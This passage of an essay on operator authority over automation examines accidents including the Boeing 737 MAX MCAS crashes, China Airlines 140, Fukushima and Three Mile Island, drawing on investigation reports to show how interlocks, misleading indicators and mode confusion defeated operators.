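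The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) came to the same conclusion in an emergency directive issued on 9 December 2014, whose text is in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015). EASA warned that, in the worst case, the nose-down movement "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs, even in the full backward position". It had described the same danger in *AD 2012-0264-E* (2012), after an incident in which it suspected that a plate fitted around the sensors had helped block them.

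The 2014 directive requires crews to switch off two of the three air-data units immediately if the nose keeps going down at a safe speed and pulling back does not stop it. They do not have to work out which vanes are frozen, because losing any two units takes the aircraft out of normal law. Crews therefore override the protection by removing the data it depends on. Lufthansa's pilots had the necessary switches within reach throughout, but they needed someone on the ground to work out which one to use.

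In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, by contrast, the pilots' trim commands did move the tail, but software repeatedly moved it back.

### The JetBlue pitch-down of October 2025

A more recent case involved a computer in the control path. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) recorded minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The crew diverted to Tampa.

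The autopilot was flying the aircraft and remained engaged. Preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, indicate that the uncontrolled movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably occurred while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. Technicians later found that the second of the aircraft's two ELACs had malfunctioned, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

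Regulators then required airlines to modify aircraft with affected ELACs. The directive, partly reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, prohibits airlines from installing an affected ELAC in a modified aircraft or converting other aircraft to the affected configuration.

These preliminary findings do not establish whether a pilot could have stopped the movement with the stick. Pilots' commands, like the autopilot's, go through the ELACs, so disconnecting the autopilot would not have bypassed the faulty computer.

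### Interlocks and the landing at Warsaw

Unlike envelope protection, which modifies a command, an interlock blocks it until certain conditions are met. Airliners have interlocks on two devices that slow them after landing. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and press the aircraft onto its wheels, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Using either in flight by mistake could be disastrous, so the interlocks block them until sensors in the landing gear detect that the aircraft is on the ground.

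On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an A320, landed at Warsaw in very bad weather, and its tyres skimmed over the water on the runway. In the Air Line Pilots Association's brief account, the computers needed weight on both main landing gears to register a landing, and there was too little. They kept the thrust reversers locked, and the pilots could not override the computers. By the time the aircraft had slowed enough for its weight to settle on the wheels, too little runway was left to stop.

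The pilots had the authority to brake and could tell that they were on the ground. Rogers's committee thought the designers had prevented one kind of pilot error but introduced an error of their own. On earlier aircraft, a pilot could deploy the spoilers and reversers by hand if the sensors failed to detect the landing. Airbus later changed the A320's logic so that weight on one side is enough to raise the spoilers slightly, which pushes the aircraft down until the rest of the system registers the landing. This made the interlock less likely to block a legitimate command, but the pilots still could not override it. The accident investigators had recommended looking into letting pilots use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the computers' conditions were not met.

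An override would also let a pilot deploy the reversers in the air, which the interlock is meant to prevent. Whether an override is worth that risk depends on how often each error happens and how bad the result is, and one accident is not enough to determine that.

### Starting and stopping protection in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers make it easy for operators to start a protective action and hard to interrupt one. Once a reactor trip has opened the breakers and the control rods are falling, no switch in the control room can stop them halfway. Emergency pumps and valves generally work in a similar way. A circuit holds the start command even if the signal that triggered it disappears, so the action runs to completion, and the operators have to take a separate, deliberate step to return the system to normal. Without this circuit, a pressure reading that hovered around its limit could start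 and stop the pumps repeatedly, and an operator who misread the situation could leave a valve half open.

Completion here means that the pumps are running and the valves are in position. The operators can still throttle or stop the pumps later, when the procedures call for it, so the rule only delays their ability to override the protection.

Starting a protective action by hand is a separate function with its own switches in the control room. It exists partly in case the automatic system fails to act, so the manual switches should share as little equipment with that system as possible. The switches still need power, as do many of the valves they operate.

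Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost electrical power on 11 March 2011. An earthquake triggered an automatic shutdown of the reactor and cut off the plant's mains supply. Emergency generators ran until the resulting tsunami flooded them, along with the batteries that powered Unit 1's instruments and many of its controls. The operators in the control room still had the authority to use every switch, but most of the circuits behind the switches had no power.

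Unit 1's isolation condenser cooled the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a tank of cool water, condensed, and flowed back by gravity, but the flow passed through electrically operated valves. Before the tsunami, the operators had been opening and closing one of these valves to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it was closed when the power failed. The loss of battery power also triggered protective logic that commanded other valves to close, because the system's designers had set it to treat a lost signal as a possible pipe break. The operators could no longer see which valves were open.

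Later the crew had to release pressure from the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor, and the control room could not open the vent valves either. Workers went into the dark reactor building and opened one with a handwheel. A team sent to open a second valve turned back because of radiation, so their colleagues had to find a portable compressor to supply the air needed to open it remotely. The pressure did not fall until the afternoon of 12 March, almost a day after the tsunami, when the fuel had already melted.

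## When the automation keeps undoing the operator's action

A pilot or the automation trims an airliner by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that carries the elevators. If the stabiliser is trimmed nose-down, the pilot can hold the nose up with the elevators, but has to keep pulling, and to pull harder the further the stabiliser moves. If the pilot moves the elevators one way while the automation moves the stabiliser the other way, both commands reach the equipment and work against each other.

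On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which commanded a climb, while the first officer pushed the column forward to continue the descent. In this mode, his push did not disconnect the autopilot. As the elevators lowered the nose, the autopilot trimmed the stabiliser nose-up, from about 5 degrees to about 12, close to the end of its travel.

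The crew then disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When the thrust increased and the captain tried to climb away, the nose rose to more than 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that let a hard push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

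In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation trimmed the other way, and it started again each time the pilots stopped it.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found during the preliminary design that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS trimmed the stabiliser nose-down. Once the angle of attack had fallen far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Boeing first intended MCAS for medium Mach numbers and later extended it to low ones.

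The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight-control computers, which alternate running MCAS from flight to flight. According to Indonesian investigators (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), each computer used only the sensor on its own side, so a single false reading was enough to activate MCAS. By contrast, the A330 in the Qantas accident had three sensors to compare, although its rules for comparing them had a gap.

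The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but this also reset it. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS would trim nose-down again if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high. Boeing's engineers had assumed that a pilot who used the switches would bring the aircraft fully back into trim, so that each new command would start from a trimmed state.

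With a working sensor, lowering the nose would bring the reading below the threshold and MCAS would stop. On the accident flights, the readings stayed above the threshold no matter how far the nose dropped, and the software did not limit how many times MCAS could repeat its command.

### How a pilot could oppose it

Pulling back on the control column, however hard, moved the elevators but did not stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser. On earlier 737s, pulling the column also operates a cutout switch that stops the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to trim nose-down when a pilot was pulling towards a high angle of attack, so Boeing changed the switching module on the first officer's side so that the cutout did not work while MCAS was active.

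The electric trim switches stopped MCAS and could reverse what it had done, but only until the five seconds had passed. They were also slower than MCAS, because with the flaps retracted the pilot's switches run the trim motor at its low rate, while MCAS used the high rate.

Moving either of the two cutout switches behind the thrust levers removed power from the trim motor and stopped MCAS. But this also disabled the pilots' own trim switches, which used the same motor, so the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it.

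The pilots could then move the stabiliser only by hand, using a wheel beside the centre console. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told The Air Current (2019) that when a pilot pulls the column to keep the nose up, the air load on the elevators also pushes against the screw that moves the stabiliser. This makes the wheel very hard to turn, and harder still as speed increases.

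Boeing's 1982 procedures for the 737-200 included a workaround for this called the "roller coaster" technique. The pilots stopped pulling, cranked the trim wheel quickly while the nose dropped, pulled up again, and repeated this until the aircraft was back in trim. The aircraft lost altitude each time. Manuals for later 737s left out these steps and mentioned only that crews might have to relieve the air loads in extreme cases.

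Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* (2020) gives figures from the Ethiopian investigation. Boeing calculated that with the stabiliser 2.5 degrees out of trim at 340 knots, turning the trim wheel would take 42 to 53 pounds of force. Correcting the error would take 40 turns. In simulator trials with the same mistrim, the investigators could not move the wheel at all above 220 knots. These results are hard to reconcile, but even if Boeing's force estimate is right, one pilot would have to turn the wheel dozens of times against a heavy load while the other struggled to keep the nose up.

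Extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS, since it worked only with the flaps fully retracted. But nobody had told pilots they could use the flap lever to switch it off, and flaps can be safely extended only below a certain speed. Boeing says that, among other changes it has since made to MCAS, pilots can now always override it with the column.

### How small trim errors add up

The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's engineers had considered a three-second activation that moved the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). This gives a rate of

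0.81 / 3 = 0.27 degrees per second

At that rate, 2.5 degrees of trim takes

2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

Flight recorder data from Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 support this. The first MCAS command moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in about nine seconds. One unit on the cockpit's trim scale is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

Suppose a crew lets each command run its full 2.5 degrees and then restores only 1.5. (The 1.5 is an invented figure, and real commands varied in size with the angle of attack and Mach number.) After three cycles, the aircraft is out of trim by

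3 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 3 degrees

The crew have responded every time, and no command was bigger than the one before, but the column is now much heavier than it was after the first.

A pilot needs longer to undo a full MCAS command than MCAS takes to carry it out. On Lion Air flight 610, the captain's first five seconds of nose-up trim recovered only about 0.9 degrees, or 0.18 degrees per second. At that rate, undoing the full 2.5 degrees takes about 14 seconds. If MCAS runs for nine seconds, the pilot corrects for 14, and MCAS restarts five seconds later, the pilot would spend half of every 28-second cycle pressing the trim switch just to return the trim to where it started. Pressing the switch sooner helps because it stops the MCAS command early, leaving less to undo.

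### The flight before the accident

On 28 October 2018, technicians in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. As the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker came on and continued for the whole flight. The left speed and altitude readings were lower than those on the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down for ten seconds.

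The crew countered several of these commands with the trim switches. According to Leeham News, the captain wanted to work out what was wrong, so he handed control to the first officer. The first officer's trim corrections were too short, and he was soon pulling on a column he could hardly hold.

The captain then moved the cutout switches, and the nose-down trimming stopped. When he restored power, the problem came back almost at once, so he cut the power again and left it off. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta. The captain's test with the switches had shown him how to stop the trimming, although his diagnosis was wrong in detail. He did not know MCAS existed, and thought false airspeed readings had disrupted the speed trim system, another function that moves the stabiliser automatically.

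He told an engineer about the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not about the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. Technicians and the next crew therefore did not learn that using the switches had worked.

### Lion Air flight 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board, and the captain's stick shaker came on again. Once the flaps had fully retracted, automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS from activating for more than two minutes, although other automatic trim continued in short bursts.

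The first officer spent part of that time looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. As he started to read it, the flaps retracted fully and MCAS became active again. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the flaps, and the crew had no reason to connect them with the trim, because neither the aircraft's manuals nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

MCAS activated 21 times in the next five and a half minutes, according to the timeline in KNKT's report. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches, often for six or seven seconds at a time. The stabiliser stayed mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units, and the aircraft stayed at around 5,000 feet. The captain was holding off a system he had never heard of, but this took nearly continuous attention. Meanwhile, the first officer was working through the airspeed checklist and answering controllers, who gave the crew a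 series of new headings.

The captain then asked the first officer to take the controls. Six seconds after the first officer confirmed that he had them, another nose-down command began. From then until just before the recording ended, less than a minute later, automatic trim ran nose-down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. The stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer's pull on the column rose from 65 pounds to 82 and then 93, while the captain was talking to a controller about the aircraft's altitude. When the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain answered, "it's ok". The descent rate then passed 10,000 feet per minute, and everyone on board died in the crash.

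The crew never used the cutout switches. KNKT concluded that they did not recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, which pilots learn to handle with those switches. It said the many alerts, the automation's repeated activations and the conversations with air traffic control contributed to their difficulty. The crew also received no alert that the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed, which would have pointed to the sensor. Because of a software error, that alert worked only if an airline had bought an optional display, and Lion Air had not.

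### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018, before the second accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive ordering a change to the MAX flight manual. The directive described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed crews to move the cutout switches and leave them there. Ethiopian Airlines revised its manuals the same day.

On 10 March 2019, flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 above the right one, and the captain's stick shaker came on. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected after 33 seconds. After the flaps had retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units.

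The captain was pulling on the column with at least 100 pounds of force but pressed the trim switch for only about two seconds, according to the BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. Five seconds later, MCAS started again. He then trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled the second command but left most of the first in place. The crew discussed the cutout switches and moved them roughly 40 seconds after the first activation, when the stabiliser was at 2.3 units. The stabiliser did not move when MCAS issued a third command.

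The captain still had to pull with about 80 pounds of force to keep the aircraft level. He asked the first officer to try trimming by hand, and eight seconds later the first officer said it was not working. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the speed rose past 340 knots, the aircraft's limit.

The flight recorder shows that a pilot made two brief nose-up trim commands about half a minute before impact. The stabiliser moved in response, so the crew had evidently restored power to its motor. Five seconds after the second command, MCAS trimmed nose-down again for about five seconds, moving the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped to more than 40 degrees below the horizon, even though the crew was pulling back on the control column with a force that investigators calculated at up to 110 pounds.

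The crews of the flight from Denpasar and flight 302 both used the cutout switches. On the flight from Denpasar, the hand wheel evidently still worked. The crew of flight 302 cut the power when the aircraft was flying fast and the stabiliser was badly out of trim, so stopping MCAS also disabled the electric trim, which was the only practical way to reverse what MCAS had done.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

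Boeing told the NTSB that it had based its safety assessment on four assumptions, which FAA guidance allowed and which it used for all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise a movement that they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it does not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
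- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing tested the hazard in a flight simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The test pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the column get heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor that would have caused this in flight, so the pilots did not get the stick shaker or the warnings that speed and altitude readings disagreed. The three airline crews had to identify several problems, not just the one the test pilots faced.

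Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator assessments of the failure included MCAS trimming to its maximum, but KNKT found that the engineers had considered only the three-second activation and not repeated activations.

The extra warnings called for different procedures. In its comments on flight 302, the BEA pointed out that a stick shaker requires pilots to begin stall recovery from memory, including a nose-down input. The airspeed disagreement requires another checklist, which begins with disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle. The runaway-stabiliser procedure requires the cutout switches. A crew that followed its training still had to work out which procedure applied. The nose-down input for stall recovery is the wrong response when the stabiliser is already pushing the nose down.

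Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS ran for up to about ten seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and began again after a pause. The turning trim wheel was also a weak clue, because the speed trim system often turns it during a normal climb. The captain of the flight from Denpasar blamed the speed trim system even after he had found the right switches.

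The captain of Lion Air 610 came closest to matching Boeing's third assumption, since he used the trim switches repeatedly. FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS* describes Boeing's expectation that pilots would first pull back on the control column and then trim away the force. The captain largely did this, but the problem continued, and the next pilot at the controls trimmed less.

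Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It reasoned that pilots could counter the failure with the elevators alone, and that the cutout switches were available but not necessary, according to findings reproduced by AirInsight. Because of this classification, which rested on an optimistic view of the pilots, Boeing did not have to carry out the more rigorous analyses that would have traced the effects of a single failed sensor.

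The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. The crews on all three flights reacted differently from one another and from what Boeing expected. The NTSB could reach its conclusion without deciding whether each pilot had acted well, because a safety assessment has to be right about what crews are likely to do.

Human-factors researchers describe automation like MCAS as strong, silent and difficult to direct. It had enough authority over the stabiliser to overpower the column, the crew received no message that it was active, and the only switches that stopped it for good also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The software followed its rules on all three flights, so engineers who count only the software as "the automation" can conclude that it worked and that the sensor or the crew failed. The crew, however,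 had to deal with the software, sensor, alerts and switches as one system.

### The dispute over flight 302

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), nearly four years after the crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report's probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" due to a false angle-of-attack reading. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) reports that Ethiopia's transport minister said MCAS had pitched the nose down until the pilot lost control.

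The NTSB and the BEA, which both took part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS contributed to the accident but thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The Ethiopians left the NTSB's comments out of the final report, so the agency took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). The BEA also published its comments, after the Ethiopians had linked to a different version from the one it had asked them to attach.

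The BEA criticized the crew's actions both before and after MCAS activated. Before it activated, the crew did not carry out the stall or airspeed procedures, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot although the stall procedure called for disengaging it. He and the first officer, who had about 300 hours of flight experience, hardly discussed what was happening. After MCAS activated, the captain used too little electric trim and never reduced the thrust. The extra speed increased the forces on the column and the hand wheel until the crew could not manage them.

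The evidence on the trim supports the BEA. Two seconds of trimming could not undo a nine-second command, and Lion Air's captain had shown that longer corrections could hold the aircraft. In simulator sessions for the investigation, crews found it instinctive to keep trimming until the force was relieved, although they recognised that so much trimming was unusual in normal flight. The stabiliser also moved when the captain or first officer restored power near the end and briefly pressed the switch. A longer press might have recovered more of the trim, and it would have delayed the next MCAS command, because the five-second delay began only when the pilot released the switch.

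It is harder to hold the crew alone responsible for the thrust. The BEA itself explained that the autothrottle should have reduced power after take-off but stayed at take-off thrust because of the damaged sensor. In the 33 seconds it was engaged, the autopilot lowered the nose to speed up towards a false minimum speed that was above the aircraft's maximum. Later, the stick shaker warned the captain that he was close to a stall while another alarm warned him that he was too fast. He could have pulled the thrust levers back, but the failed sensor that had helped cause the excess speed also gave him a reason not to slow down.

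The two sides also disagree about what the crew knew. The Ethiopian investigators criticised the lack of information about MCAS for pilots. NTSB (2023) called this criticism misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. But the BEA found that Ethiopian Airlines had distributed it only through an electronic system that could not confirm whether pilots had read and understood it. The crew used the cutout switches, which suggests that they had learned at least part of the procedure.

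The investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, whereas the NTSB and BEA concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. The cause matters for deciding who was at fault for the sensor failure, but MCAS would have responded to the false reading the same way in either case.

Each of the parties had some stake in the matter. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing designed and built the aircraft. The NTSB had still criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019, and those criticisms weaken any argument that flight 302's crew should have reacted as Boeing expected. The BEA thought the physical effort of pulling on the column had probably reduced the crew's awareness and their ability to choose the right action.

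The BEA's and Ethiopian accounts are compatible if they refer to different moments. Early in the flight, when the motor was powered and the aircraft was slower, the captain could have trimmed out the first command and then cut the power. By the time the first officer tried the hand wheel, the stabiliser was about 2.5 degrees out of trim and the aircraft was flying at 340 knots, far above the speed at which investigators found the wheel immovable in the simulator.

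## Whether the operator can tell what the system is doing

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had to choose among several alarms and procedures in very little time. The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, faced a similar problem in 1979 but had hours to solve it. Their controls for the emergency pumps worked throughout, but for more than two hours they did not realise that the reactor was losing water.

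### The valve and the light

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was running at 97 percent power on 28 March 1979 when, just after 4 a.m., the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. The steam generators were removing less heat, so the water in the reactor got hotter and expanded. This compressed the steam at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the system under pressure, and a relief valve there opened to let steam out. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically.

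The relief valve should have closed about five seconds after the trip, when the pressure had dropped to 2,205 pounds per square inch, but it stuck open. Steam and then water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed the block valve, a backup valve on the same line.

At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel indicated that the power holding the relief valve open had gone off. The light depended on the command to the valve rather than the valve's position, so it looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed open. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the operators relied on this light and did not heed other signs that the valve was open.

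They also missed a problem that their instruments showed correctly. An operator saw that three emergency pumps had started automatically to feed the steam generators, but he did not notice two lights showing that a valve on each supply line was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The closed valves kept any water from getting through until Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, found them after eight minutes and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the crew another problem to think about while they looked for the main one.

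### Why the water level rose

Reactors of this type had no gauge for the water level around the fuel. Operators used the level in the pressuriser to judge how much water the system held. This normally works because the rest of the system is full, so any gain or loss of water changes the level there. If a pipe lower down leaks, the level and the pressure both fall.

At Three Mile Island the leak was at the top of the pressuriser. As steam escaped, the pressure fell throughout the system, and water could flow up into the pressuriser to replace the steam. The water level in the pressuriser also rose because the steam generators had boiled dry and the water in the reactor was heating up and expanding again.

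Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the reactor began to boil. At the normal pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 650°F, well above the reactor's operating temperature. At 1,350 pounds, it boils at about 580°F, close to the temperature the reactor's water was already at. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose as the reactor emptied.

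The falling pressure had meanwhile started the emergency cooling system's high-pressure injection pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. Instructors had taught the operators not to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water. The steam in the pressuriser acts as a cushion. Without it, a small change in water volume causes a large change in pressure, which is hard to control and may damage the system.

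About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Edward Frederick, the other control room operator, shut one down and cut the flow from the second to under 100 gallons a minute. He later told the commission that the rapidly rising level had made him think the pumps were injecting too much water.

The system lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, through the relief valve and through a drain line that the operators used to bring the level down. On average, that is

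32,000 / 100 = 320 gallons per minute

Full injection would have supplied about three times as much water as the leak released, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the loss. The comparison is rough because the leak rate varied, but it agrees with the President's Commission's finding that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

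Every command the operators gave the pumps took effect. They could have restored full flow or closed the block valve at any time, but they thought the reactor had too much water and that the relief valve was already shut.

### The signs that the crew explained away

The most direct clue was the temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve. One emergency procedure stated that 200°F meant an open valve, and another instructed operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But a slightly leaking valve had kept the pipe hot for some time. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some above 200°F. He recalled a reading of about 230°F on the day of the accident, though the recorded data went up to 285°F. He attributed the reading to heat left over from when the valve had opened, as it was supposed to.

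At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. Frederick heard from the auxiliary building that the sump held more than six feet of water, and the control room computer gave the same figure. He did not know where the water came from and recommended turning off the sump pumps in case the water was radioactive. A few minutes after five, the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage and turned off two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41.

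The crew could have told from the pressure and temperature gauges that the water was boiling, but they would have had to compare the two readings and disregard the pressuriser level. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45. He told the commission that he had never seen a high pressuriser level and low pressure at the same time.

Nobody has established who thought of closing the block valve. On a conference call shortly after six, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked whether it was shut, and Kunder sent someone to find out. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that he and his colleagues did so because they could think of nothing else to do. They closed it at 6:22, after the water had dropped below the top of the core. They did not turn the injection pumps fully back on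 for almost another hour.

### Missing, misleading and excessive information

Missing information can prevent an operator from noticing a problem or narrowing down what it is. At Three Mile Island, the crew had no direct reading of the valve's position or of the water around the fuel. An operator who knows that a reading is missing can look for a substitute, such as the temperature of a pipe, but it helps to know where to look. The President's Commission found that some important indicators were on the back of the control panel and that several instruments had gone off the end of their scales.

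Misleading information prevents the operator from choosing the right action and may lead to a harmful one. At Three Mile Island, the operators had no reason to look for other evidence of whether the relief valve was open, because its indicator light seemed to tell them. The pressuriser gauge was more dangerous because it led them to cut the emergency cooling. It measured the water level in the pressuriser correctly, but that level no longer corresponded to the amount of water in the reactor.

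Too much information keeps the operator from finding what matters in time. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The plant's architect-engineer, Burns and Roe, had recognised this danger during design but never resolved it. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Faust told the commission he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A control room operator had complained to his superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing.

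Designers can fix a missing reading by adding an instrument, but each new instrument gives operators more to monitor. At Three Mile Island, a sensor on the relief valve itself would have removed a misleading indication without adding another light. The pressuriser level was harder to interpret because the gauge was working, and the operators needed to know under what conditions to stop trusting it.

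### Davis-Besse and what the crew had learned

Another crew had already made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators stopped the injection. They recognised the leak and closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and there was no serious damage.

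The President's Commission found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the incident, but neither told other plants what operators should do. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, also described the danger more than a year before the accident. None of this information reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks when it licensed plants, although a 1974 government study had shown that small leaks were much more likely.

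The commission found the crew's training deficient and their procedures inadequate, including the one for a stuck-open relief valve. It also found that the operators' improper decisions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. Mike Derivan, who was shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, thinks this was unfair to them. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he argues that both crews cut the injection because their instructors had told them to.

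According to Derivan, Babcock & Wilcox taught operators a rule for controlling the injection during a leak, and the rule was correct for leaks in the parts of the system that hold water. The company did not understand that a steam leak at the top of the pressuriser would make the water level rise, so its simulator training left that case out. Derivan says the company also enforced the rule strictly, and an operator who failed to apply it would fail the certification exam.

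Derivan's best evidence is an exchange of memos at Babcock & Wilcox in November 1977. Kelly, an engineer worried by Davis-Besse, proposed guidelines on when operators should stop the injection. His colleague Walters replied that the operators had responded correctly given their training, and that he and the training department assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak. Derivan adds that all five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse had agreed with stopping the pumps. Including those at Three Mile Island, he counts about a dozen people at two plants who made the same choice.

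That so many people made the same mistake suggests that the cause was what they had learned. Derivan is less convincing on why the official investigations did not say this more plainly. He speculates that they wanted to avoid implicating the manufacturer before a lawsuit, but he cites no document for this, and the commission did criticise the company for ignoring the warnings. He also supervised one of the two crews, so he has a personal interest in the matter.

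Derivan's account explains the first few minutes better than the next two hours. The rule about the level required the operators to cut the injection, but it did not require them to ignore a hot drain pipe or a flooded sump. Derivan worked out within about 20 minutes that the valve was open. Davis-Besse was an easier case, because its reactor was at 9 percent power, so there was less decay heat to remove and the crew had longer to think. Yet even after his crew understood why the level was off the scale and knew the gauge was misleading them, they were reluctant to go against the rule and restart the injection.

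### Mode confusion

An airline pilot can read every instrument correctly and still be wrong about what the automation will do next, because its response depends on its mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. Typing a word into a text editor that is set to accept commands is an example.

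The editor changes modes only when its user does something. A flight management system also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude, or when the pilot has asked for a climb so steep that the speed would become unsafe. The pilot can therefore end up in the wrong mode without touching anything. Sarter and Woods use the term mode awareness for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do.

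They give an example from an airliner in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle on the same display. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same there. At a ground speed of 140 knots, or about 14,180 feet per minute, a 2.5-degree descent means losing height at

14,180 × tan 2.5° ≈ 620 feet per minute

A pilot who enters a descent angle while the automation is set for vertical speed would descend about four times as fast as intended. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Pritchett (1995) tested whether airline pilots would notice such a mix-up. Twelve pilots flew simulated approaches by descent angle, and on one approach an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical-speed mode. Ten of the pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off its path.

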